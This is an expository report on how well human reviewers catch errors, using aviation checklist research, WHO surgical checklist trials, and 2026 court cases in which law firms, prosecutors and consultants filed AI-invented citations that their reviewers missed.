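| Poor planning for, or response to, a contingency | 57 | 3 (5%) |
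| Required verification skipped | 113 | 1 (1%) |

The overall 18% is not quite a detection rate, because some deviations were sensible. For example, the monitoring pilot has to announce when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from its assigned altitude, but may be right to answer a controller first. Pilots may also notice a deviation and let it go. In earlier simulator research, the most common reason pilots gave for not challenging an error was that it seemed too minor. The second row of the table is a better guide to subtle errors, since a system usually has a correct setting and the wrong one can matter. Crews and others around them corrected about half of the deviations in that row.

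Other researchers have found higher rates, with 36% of errors caught in a 1999 audit of airline flights and 63% in a 2006 simulator study. Dismukes and Berman think their figure is lower partly because they counted trivial deviations. They also had only one observer, who could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not exactly where the pilot was looking. The crews knew that Berman was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

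All these figures describe what happened after something had gone wrong, which was rare given the number of opportunities. At one airline the routine checklists contained 197 challenges and responses per flight, and each could go wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated in well under 1% of cases. So pilots are very good at doing the task correctly but much less good at catching the rare errors. This is discouraging for AI review, because when an AI tool writes the draft, the professional no longer does the task and is left to catch the errors.

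Detection also depended on rank. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, but first officers caught only 12.1% of the deviations made by captains who were flying. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or been reluctant to point them out. A law firm that has trainees check partners' AI-assisted briefs could have a similar problem.

### Why the pilots missed things

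Pilots sometimes answered a checklist challenge without looking. One captain responded "Closed" to "Doors?" while looking at a flight bag, although a cargo door was open. The first officer caught the error. Another captain looked straight at a switch and said "On" when it was off. Berman and Dismukes call this "looking without seeing". The switch has been in the right position on almost every earlier flight, so the pilot sees what they expect to see. Similarly, a pilot who remembers setting a switch may be remembering the previous flight, a few hours earlier.

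Interruptions caused other lapses. In 42 cases pilots left out a checklist item or did it incompletely or wrongly, sometimes because they put it off and then forgot it. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, explain that people who are interrupted often don't form a definite intention to return to the task, and then nothing reminds them to. A reviewer who takes a phone call halfway through checking a list of citations could easily resume in the wrong place.

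On 17 occasions pilots ran the checklist from memory, and nobody corrected them. On another 48 they skipped the flow, or most of it, and used only the list, which removed the double check. After hundreds of flights, pilots find it slow to read out each item and wasteful to check something twice within minutes. They also get little feedback when they skip a check, because the switch is usually already in the right place.

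These explanations are plausible, but Dismukes and Berman could not test them because they did not interview the crews about their deviations. They noticed that a checklist's wording can lead to mistakes. At one airline, a single response to "Hydraulics" covered both the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front, and some pilots looked only at the switches. Separate responses for the switches and gauges would help, although a longer list has more items to miss. Similarly, a law firm's checklist might replace "citations checked" with "case opened", "quotation compared" and "reasoning read".

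On 14 August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its cabin pressure control on manual, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed this in their preparations and again on two checklists. As the aircraft climbed, an alarm warned of low cabin pressure, but they seem to have mistaken it for a different warning that uses the same horn. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. On one of the 60 flights that Berman observed, the crew also left the pressure system in the wrong mode and missed it on two checklists, but that flight did not end in an accident.

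### What accident reports can and cannot show

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates crashes. Its 1994 report, *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the agency had found the crew at least partly responsible. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. Ten of the accidents happened during take-off, and in six of those the crew had skipped a checklist or done it badly. One crew tried to take off with the controls locked, the same mistake as in 1935.

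Dismukes and Berman's 2008 presentation covers 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

Accident reports can't tell us how often monitoring fails, because when the monitoring pilot catches an error, there is usually no accident and the case never enters the sample. The 31 cases out of 37 therefore mean that 84% of the accidents involved a monitoring failure, not that monitoring fails 84% of the time. Suppose that crews make 1,000 errors that will each cause a crash unless the monitoring pilot catches them. If the monitoring pilots catch 990, there are ten crashes, and if they catch only 500, there are 500. The detection rate is 99% in the first case and 50% in the second, but in both cases investigators find a monitoring failure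 in every crash. Court decisions about false citations have the same limitation.

Accident reports are more useful for showing which errors are hard to challenge. Of the 70 unchallenged errors in the NTSB's cases, 28 were poor decisions, and 20 of those were failures to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach to the runway. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the regulator, the NTSB suggested that inaction attracts less attention than a wrong action and gives a first officer no obvious moment to speak up. Reviewers of AI drafts have similar difficulty with missing material.

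### How flying stays safe anyway

Airline accidents are nevertheless rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal. From 2021 to 2025 there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016.

If the rate on Berman's 60 flights applied worldwide, which nobody has established, pilots would have left about 475 million deviations uncorrected in 2025, or more than nine million for each accident.

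One reason is that most deviations do little harm. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. In 89% of cases, the only visible effect was a weaker safeguard. Only 44 deviations, or 8.5%, put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with less fuel than the required reserve, and the crews still had time to recover.

That slack was especially important during landings. On 11 of the 60 flights, the approach was unstable, for example because the aircraft was too high or too fast. Eight crews continued below the height at which their airline required them to abandon the landing. All eight stabilized the approach before touching down, but one did so only 200 feet above the ground. Each success can make the rule seem less necessary, as Vaughan described at NASA.

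Other safeguards depend only partly on the pilots' attention. If the monitoring pilot forgets to announce an altitude, the autopilot normally still levels the aircraft off. If someone has set the autopilot wrongly, an air traffic controller may notice, or a collision warning may sound. Warnings can also fail. In August 2008, an airliner crashed in Madrid after its crew tried to take off without extending the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at low speed. The alarm that should have alerted them did not sound. Similar accidents happened in the United States in 1987 and 1988.

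Many teams that review AI output also have slack, and they get some warnings from tools such as citation checkers and software tests. But reviewers get no warning when a medical note contains a plausible finding that nobody mentioned.

### Learning from errors that did no harm

Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. One crew reported that, on approach to Eagle, Colorado, their aircraft flew towards the navigation point AIGLE instead of AQILA. They had compared the computer's list with the chart, but the names looked so similar that they missed the difference. A controller saw that they were too low and told them to climb. Nobody was hurt, so without the report there might have been no public record of this subtle error.

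Pilots' voluntary error reports can change procedures. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) cites an analysis of 200 such reports, in which three-quarters of monitoring errors happened while the aircraft was climbing, descending or approaching to land. US Airways therefore asked pilots to discuss the landing before they began to descend, and to concentrate on the altitude during the last 1,000 feet of a climb or descent. Voluntary reports can show which parts of a flight need closer monitoring, but not how often errors occur, because pilots don't report errors they never noticed.

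Airlines also send observers on ordinary flights. Burian cites a 2013 audit of more than 14,000 flights, in which crews with poor or marginal monitoring mishandled two to three times as many errors as crews with outstanding monitoring. This doesn't prove that monitoring caused the difference, since a crew that monitors badly may do other things badly too.

People who review AI drafts appear to have no comparable reporting system. A lawyer who catches a false quotation an hour before filing has nowhere obvious to report it. If reviewers could add such near misses to a shared, confidential collection, other firms could learn when a new version of a tool starts making a different kind of mistake.

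Simulators let pilots practise on errors that rarely occur in real flights. Sumwalt and colleagues describe how US Airways instructors occasionally introduced a subtle failure, such as an autopilot that did not level off at the right altitude. Pilots tended to miss it the first time and sometimes the second, but by the third session they usually understood why monitoring mattered. This is the trainers' impression; when Sumwalt and colleagues wrote, the airline was still looking for a way to compare monitoring before and after the programme. Reviewers of AI drafts could similarly practise on planted errors. Airline pilots have to pass regular simulator checks to keep flying, but no regulator appears to require such practice for reviewers.

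Finally, independent agencies investigate airline accidents. In the US, the NTSB can examine the crew, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, and then recommend changes, but it can't force anyone to adopt them. After a 1987 crash in Detroit, it asked the regulator to find out which kinds of checklist work best, and in 1992 it formally rated the response unacceptable. Investigation is also uneven around the world. According to IATA, countries completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023.

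No permanent body investigates every serious AI error in professional firms the way the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. Judges look into individual cases, but mainly to decide whether to punish the lawyer, and they have little reason to study the software's design. The Auditor General of Ontario came closer by examining how the province had tested and approved its AI scribes, but that was a single audit.

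### What a checklist cannot list

Even if law firms and hospitals copied all of these practices, checking an AI tool's work would still be harder than checking switches in a cockpit. A particular aircraft has the same controls on every flight, and its designers know which settings are dangerous, so someone can list every item that matters before take-off. An AI tool can make an error anywhere in a document, including in a sentence that nobody would think to put on a checklist.

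A checklist can still require specific checks, such as a lawyer opening every cited case or a doctor comparing every dose with the order. These checks should catch many errors of the kinds a firm already knows about. An instruction such as "look for missing arguments" is much weaker, because the reviewer has to work out which arguments should have been there.

Berman's flights suggest that people may be much more likely to correct an error when something in the cockpit shows it. When someone had set a system wrongly, a switch or display usually showed the mistake, and someone corrected about half of these errors. When a crew failed to plan for a problem, such as reports of a slippery runway, nothing on the instrument panel showed what they had left out, and someone corrected only three of those 57 lapses.

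## Safety checklists in operating theatres

Surgical complications are common enough for researchers to measure whether a checklist prevents them, which is hardly possible with airline accidents because they are so rare. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical checklist similar to those in cockpits, and thousands of hospitals adopted it. Researchers have since compared deaths and complications before and after hospitals began to use it. Some found that deaths fell by almost half, but the largest early study of compulsory use found no clear benefit.

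### The three pauses

The team goes through the list's 19 items aloud at three points. At the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, a nurse and the anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body. They also ask about allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding. At the "time out", just before the first cut, the whole team confirms the patient's identity and the operation again and checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention the difficulties they expect. At the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete and reads out the labels on any tissue samples. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

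The timing matters because some mistakes become much harder to fix later. Patients can't say which knee hurts once they are asleep, and a missing sponge is easier to retrieve while the patient is still in the operating theatre.

The list is also supposed to get people to speak up. In WHO's (2009) manual for hospitals, one person, often a nurse, runs the list and may stop the team from continuing until each step is complete. At the time out, everyone gives their name and role, so that they know who can do what in an emergency. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, goes further in its guide, asking whether everyone in the room, including observers and equipment makers' representatives, will have a chance to speak before the first cut. The hope is that a junior nurse who has already spoken will find it easier to interrupt a surgeon later.

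WHO acknowledged that a nurse who holds up an operation may irritate colleagues, and advised hospitals to choose whoever runs the checklist carefully. It also warned against "rote recitation". It recommended that each pause take no more than a minute and that every item call for a specific action.

### The first eight hospitals

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

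The researchers also recorded whether staff carried out six basic safety steps, such as counting sponges and giving antibiotics on time. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before they began using the checklist and 56.7% afterwards. Even with the checklist, and with researchers recording the steps, staff missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients.

Results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist did not work the same way everywhere. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That hospital accounts for about half of the total fall in infections. The checklist probably helped there mainly by getting staff to give a drug on time, rather than by helping them notice mistakes.

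At another hospital, staff completed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also required introductions and briefings, so better teamwork may explain the drop. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that results were no better when an observer was in the room, but staff knew about the new checklist either way.

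This was a before-and-after study with no comparison group of hospitals, so it can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. But the study took less than a year, too short for the long, gradual improvement in surgical safety to have cut deaths by almost half.

### A whole province adopts the list

From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures at 101 hospitals before adoption with 106,370 after it. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

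The checklist may still have helped. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the observed fall was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But an effect as large as the one in the first eight hospitals is very unlikely.

Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, six had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five such changes. If only the six with good results had published them, surgeons would have read only favourable reports. Urbach and colleagues suspected that something similar had happened with earlier single-hospital studies.

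Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Nearly all had run a training or introduction programme, but the province did not require formal team training. Each hospital introduced the checklist in its own way.

### A trial with staggered starts

The best-designed study is a Norwegian trial by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the new treatment but the groups start at different times, in random order. The groups were five surgical specialties at two hospitals. After three months without the checklist, one specialty began to use it, followed by another every three to four weeks. The researchers could therefore compare specialties with and without the checklist in the same weeks, and each specialty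 with its own past. If something else had made surgery safer that spring, specialties still waiting for the checklist should have improved too.

The complication rate fell from 19.9% to 12.4% across all operations after the checklist was introduced, and to 11.5% where teams used all three parts. Deaths also fell, but again the difference could be due to chance.

| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
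|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Norway, list fully used | 1.6% | 1.0% | 19.9% | 11.5% |

The mix of operations changed during the Norwegian trial. Orthopaedic operations, which had fewer complications than heart surgery, made up 33% of operations without the checklist and 55% of those with it. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, but the result hardly changed, and the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist.

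A more serious problem is that the adjusted figure leaves out 820 operations in which teams skipped some or all of the list. Those teams may have been busier or had sicker patients. The published percentages imply that about 15% of these operations led to complications, less than the 19.9% before the list was introduced. Using part of the list may help, or some of the improvement may have had another cause. Because the study covered only five specialties, a change in one large department could also have affected the result.

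### Why the results conflict

In *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), published in the medical journal *BMJ*, David Urbach and Justin Dimick debated Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had led the checklist's introduction. Urbach and Dimick thought the checklist improved teamwork and wanted hospitals to keep using it. But they doubted that it could halve deaths, because most hospitals already required most of its steps and none had been shown to reduce deaths by itself.

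Haynes and Gawande objected that the Ontario study looked at results too soon, only three months after hospitals adopted the list. But Urbach and colleagues had deliberately left out the first three months, and longer periods gave similar results. In the original eight hospitals, researchers began counting results in the first week. If hospitals need much longer than three months to benefit, it is hard to see how those eight improved so quickly. The objection is persuasive only if hospitals that are required to use a list learn more slowly than hospitals with enthusiastic leaders and visiting researchers. That is plausible, but it would mean that those leaders and researchers may matter as much as the list.

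They also pointed out that many of the Ontario operations were minor, such as eye surgery, where hardly anyone dies. AHRQ PSNet similarly suggested that a checklist may not help once complications are already rare. This could explain some of the difference in complications, but it does not explain the difference in deaths very well. Among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was introduced was 1.71%, slightly higher than the rate in the original eight hospitals, and it fell by only about 8%, to 1.58%.

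Scotland had a much larger fall. Haynes and Gawande cited *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, in which Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the list. Deaths among patients who did not have surgery showed no such fall, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is unlikely to explain the result. Better surgical techniques could still explain it, since they would help only surgical patients. The list was also only part of the programme, which Gawande, a co-author of the study, called a "multi-year effort", according to the Scottish Government's *Fall in post surgical deaths*.

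The two sides also disagreed about South Carolina, where hospitals could join a programme that combined the checklist with coaching and team training. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in hospitals that completed the programme but did not fall in the others. Urbach and Dimick replied that the state as a whole showed no effect, and that hospitals able to finish such a programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. Haynes and Gawande largely accepted that these studies may select for teams that were ready to improve, but argued that even motivated teams need tools.

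Comparing patients within a hospital creates the same difficulty. In one Dutch hospital, where teams fully completed the list for only 39% of operations, patients with a complete list had less than half the usual odds of dying. But a team rushing to save someone's life may skip the list, so an incomplete list can be a sign of a dangerous operation instead of the cause of a bad result. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the list for 38% of emergency operations and had held the time out in only 67%.

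The studies suggest that the checklist can reduce complications when hospitals introduce it carefully, and the Norwegian trial is the best evidence for that. The almost 50% fall in deaths probably won't be repeated. Newer reviews have not settled how large the effect is, since they mostly cover the same kinds of studies. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of which was a randomised trial.

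### Ticked boxes and spoken checks

Another explanation for the Ontario result is that teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Urbach and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They had only the hospitals' own reports of how often teams used the list, and those reports can be badly wrong.

Hospitals in Colorado described the surgical safety checklist as standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to ten of them and found that teams often did not fully follow it (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). Haynes and Gawande described a similar pattern in England, where the health service made the checklist compulsory early on with little support. Hospitals there recorded very high completion rates, but meaningful use was inconsistent.

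*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' records with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen, made with a system called the OR Black Box. The hospital used its own 28-item version of the checklist, and a nurse ticked the items off on a computer. When reviewing the recordings, the researchers counted an item as complete only if somebody mentioned it aloud at the right time. Teams had completed an average of 89% of the items according to the records, but 47% according to the recordings.

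| Item | Complete in the record | Spoken at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, just before the first cut | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Surgeon's expected difficulties | 41 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Need for antibiotics | 31 of 45 | 5 of 45 |
| Introductions by the team | 43 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| Count of needles, sponges and instruments | 42 of 42 sign outs | 15 of 36 sign outs |

The teams held a sign in and a time out in every operation, so a manager who checked only whether these pauses took place would have found no problem. Staff recorded a sign out for 42 operations but held it at the right time in only 36, so at least six records were wrong.

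The 47% makes the teams look more careless than they were. Nurses counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign out. Anaesthetists checked the blood oxygen monitor without announcing it. The recordings also can't show whether a patient got antibiotics that nobody mentioned. But silent checks defeat part of the list's purpose, because colleagues can't correct something they don't hear. Introductions, which were supposed to make it easier to speak up, were among the items that teams almost always ticked but almost never did. Some team members may already have known each other. In that case, WHO allows them to confirm this instead of introducing themselves, but they should still do so aloud.

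The study covers a single operating theatre and only 45 operations. *The operating room black box*, an earlier study using the same kind of recordings at a US centre, reports broadly similar results. Teams there held the time out in every operation, but their average score for its quality was 61%. After the hospital changed its policy, the quality score for the end-of-operation discussion rose only from 66% to 71%.

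Most studies of the checklist don't show whether teams used it properly. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reviewed 300 studies, and only 38% of them gave any description of how teams completed the checklist. Among those that did, the benefits were clearer for communication and attitudes to safety than for complications and deaths. Without such a description, readers of a study that finds no benefit often can't tell whether the checklist failed or teams didn't use it. That uncertainty remains for Ontario, where nobody recorded the operations.

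### What carries over to AI review

None of this research measured whether a checklist helps people catch an AI's mistakes. The operating teams confirmed facts about a patient and prepared for known dangers, whereas the radiologists in the experiments with wrong AI advice had to recognise an unfamiliar error in a convincing suggestion. The fall in infections at one hospital is therefore no reason to expect that a checklist would help a lawyer notice that an AI has misdescribed a court decision.

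The mismatch between the ticked checklists and the recordings is more relevant, because organisations that use AI also rely on people to confirm that they have checked something. In Copenhagen, the nurse at the computer ticked boxes for the whole team. A law firm would have the same weakness if an assistant ticked "all citations verified" on behalf of the lawyer who did the reading.

A firm could compare a sample of these forms with logs of which documents the reviewers opened. If reviewers marked 98% of the citations as checked but the logs show that they opened only half of the sources, the firm should find out why before blaming them. They may have read some cases on paper, lacked time, or found that some items on the form make no sense for their work.

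The surgical studies also suggest that a successful pilot may not predict the results of a wider rollout. Suppose a hospital group tests a procedure for checking AI-written notes in one department, with a keen senior doctor and weekly visits from the project team, and errors fall by half. If the group then simply emails 40 other departments an order to adopt the procedure, it should not count on the same result. After the Ontario study, the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape recommended that governments fund local efforts to introduce the surgical checklist instead of making it compulsory. Lifebox's *Checking In On the Checklist* favours combining accountability from above with changes to the checklist by the people who use it. A rule that everyone must check AI output may still be necessary, but staff also need the time and training to follow it.

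A firm could use the Norwegian design to test whether its own checklist works. Its departments would start using the list one per month, in random order, and the firm would plant the same kinds of errors in every department's drafts throughout. If each department's detection rate rose soon after it started using the list, the list would be the likely cause. If every department improved in the same month, the firm would have reason to suspect another cause, such as an update to the AI tool that made the planted errors easier to spot.

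## Law firms and prosecutors that filed AI errors

Organisations seldom publish the errors their reviewers miss, but a lawyer who files a false citation may have to explain to a judge how it happened. In 2026 two large law firms, Sullivan & Cromwell and Pinsent Masons, had to do so. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, also admitted citing cases that do not exist. These admissions show how checks fail in ordinary work, rather than in a study with planted errors.

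### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the most prestigious firms on Wall Street. In April 2026 it represented the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company at the centre of an alleged fraud in Cambodia. On 9 April it filed an emergency motion asking a New York bankruptcy court to help the liquidators find and protect the company's assets. Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented Prince companies that objected, noticed problems and alerted Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of the problems on the evening of 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later.

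In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and described the precautions that should have prevented them. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so. The firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to check every AI answer and citation independently.

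Whoever prepared the motion did not follow these rules. The firm's general procedure for reviewing legal citations should have caught the errors even if nobody knew that AI was involved, but did not. The letter does not identify who used the tool or who reviewed the citations. It also does not say whether the reviewers skipped the sources or opened them and overlooked the differences.

The attached list of corrections covers 42 paragraphs and footnotes. Half are in the motion, and the firm found the other half when it reread everything else it had filed in the case. Many of the corrections only change a page number, but others are more serious. The motion quoted a 2023 decision as finding that the defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets", but the corrected version quotes only a "cause for concern" that assets might be moved or hidden. The firm also deleted a claim that section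 1519(b) of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a court to act without hearing the other side. That subsection is about when temporary relief ends.

Some of the errors were probably human. Sullivan & Cromwell thought that some errors in the motion were at least partly manual, though it didn't say which, and that none of the errors in the other papers came from AI. Most errors in the other papers were small, such as wrong paragraph numbers, but one confused a section of the Bankruptcy Code with a procedural rule, and two gave wrong subtitles for reports by the UN and Amnesty International. AI tools also produce plausible wrong titles, so outsiders can't be sure that the firm classified these two errors correctly.

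The judge let the liquidators start gathering information in the United States on 22 April, according to Law360's *Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). There appears to be no published sanction against the firm.

### Pinsent Masons and the rule that did not exist

Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, made its errors while handling a routine application. An insolvency practitioner was changing jobs, and the firm asked the High Court to transfer his cases and release him from liability for them. The judge, Mullen (2026), describes what followed in detail in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, because the firm gave the court its internal messages and 59 pages of AI chats. On 20 March 2026, Mullen asked the firm what power the court had to release a liquidator.

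A junior solicitor put the question to an AI program the firm was trying out. It first cited a rule that is really about inspecting court files. The solicitor then asked about rule 12.37, and the program answered that rule 12.37(5) expressly allowed the release. When the solicitor asked for the exact words, it produced a convincing but fictitious paragraph of legislation, along with a warning to verify the wording on the government's legislation website. The solicitor emailed the paragraph to a senior associate without the warning or any mention of AI.

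The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none. She assumed her colleague had found something she had missed, and asked for a letter to the court. On 30 March, two experienced lawyers approved the letter.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | The junior solicitor sends the draft to the senior associate and a partner |
| 1:10 pm | The partner, a solicitor for over 25 years, replies that it looks "good to go" |
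| 2:10 pm | The senior associate approves it after a cursory look, because the partner has checked it |
| 2:27 pm | The junior solicitor asks the AI program again for the exact words of the rule |
| By 2:42 pm | The program fails to retrieve the rule, and its replies repeatedly recommend looking it up |
| 2:51 pm | The junior solicitor sends the letter, having removed the quotation marks but left the false text |

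The senior associate was relying on the partner's check, but the partner had not looked up the rule either. Mullen was surprised to read of such a clear power in a chapter of the rules he sometimes consulted. He looked up rule 12.37(5), found that it concerned something else, and searched the rules for the quoted phrases without finding them.

The firm made things worse when it replied to his next question by saying that the paragraph was a summary of several provisions and that nobody had intended it as a quotation. The junior solicitor had also used the AI program to draft this explanation. After the solicitor pasted in the real rule, the program correctly reported that the quotation was not in it and recommended admitting this frankly. The solicitor instead asked it to explain why the firm had cited the rule. The senior associate approved the result without finding out where the text had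 come from, and the partner never saw it.

Pinsent Masons' policy required users to fact-check all AI output and a qualified person to check client work. Both senior lawyers told the court that they had not known AI was involved, and the senior associate had not known that AI tools invent things. But they could have looked up the quotation on which the whole letter depended without knowing either fact.

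The firm reported itself to the solicitors' regulator and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen publicly criticised the firm and the two senior lawyers. He thought the junior solicitor might well have been seriously careless rather than dishonest, and left the regulator to investigate.

### Two false citations from prosecutors

In July 2026 the CPS admitted citing AI-invented cases to the High Court in an extradition dispute. The mistake emerged early enough that it did not influence the judgment, according to *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026).

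In October the High Court heard a challenge to a CPS decision to continue prosecuting a child. A senior prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to *R v J*, a supposed 2024 case that does not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The child's lawyers objected that the principles she had cited were not in that case either.

The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but considered only whether the principles themselves were correct, and rejected the lawyers' criticisms of them. They did not explain how *R v J* got into the record, and nobody has established that AI produced it. Rose does not identify who used AI in July or who reviewed either document, so these cases show much less about the CPS's checks than the Pinsent Masons judgment shows about that firm's.

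The October case shows why a false citation can be hard to notice. Several of the legal principles were uncontroversial, and a lawyer who reads a correct statement of the law has little reason to doubt the case cited for it.

### Judges and consultants

Judges' own staff have made similar mistakes. Particle News summarises letters from two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, who withdrew faulty orders in 2025. A law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft one order, and an intern for Neals had used ChatGPT without permission. Their offices issued early drafts before fully reviewing them. Lawyers then pointed out errors such as misquotations and references to people who were not parties to the case.

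Outside the courts, the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct a report it wrote for the Australian government in 2025 under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report examined a system that penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions for their benefits. It cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a judge. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the government department that published the report caught these errors. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a legal scholar whose work he knew. Deloitte repaid part of its fee and issued a new version disclosing that it had used an AI model.

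Expertise helped Rudge the same way it helped Mullen. Each knew the subject well enough to find a reference surprising and looked into it. The senior associate at Pinsent Masons also knew enough to be surprised, but she trusted her colleague.

### Opponents as checkers

An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to find fault, and didn't help to write the document. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that lawyers at Boies Schiller, the firm that spotted Sullivan & Cromwell's errors, had apologised to a court in Washington state earlier in 2026 for missing AI errors by a lawyer from another firm on their side. This is only one firm, and different lawyers may have been involved, but the contrast suggests that people read an opponent's work more sceptically than an ally's.

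Opponents cannot catch errors in time if they see a document late or not at all. Nobody opposed the application in the Pinsent Masons case, and Mullen noted that this made the court particularly vulnerable. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion asked for some emergency orders without notice to the other side. If the judge had relied on a false citation to grant them, Boies Schiller could only have objected afterwards.

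Opposing lawyers can have the same weaknesses. In June 2026, Amir reported on a case in which both sides had relied on AI (*Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

Most professional documents have no opponent to check them. In the *Law Society Gazette*, Joanna Goodman cites Alex Smith of the software company iManage, who expects court opponents to expose many AI errors but thinks a mistake in a contract may stay hidden until a dispute. For example, if an AI tool drafts a clause that lets a supplier raise its prices without limit and both companies' lawyers miss it, nobody may notice until the supplier uses it years later. A patient is even less able to catch an error in a medical note, which they may never read.

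### What the databases count

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a breakdown for the United States. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026) keeps a separate list of UK cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

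| Collection | Date | Cases | Lawyers | People representing themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, worldwide | November 2026 | 2,334 | More than 800 | More than half |
| Charlotin, United States | June 2026 | 1,058 | About 40% | About 60% |
| Lee, United Kingdom | October 2026 | 100 | 18% | 64% |

The remaining 18% of Lee's entries are mixed or unclear. His list includes suspected and disputed cases, and he counts lawyers who represent themselves as people without lawyers. Charlotin mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. In a third count, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. That count also covers other problems, such as AI-written witness statements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With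 Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

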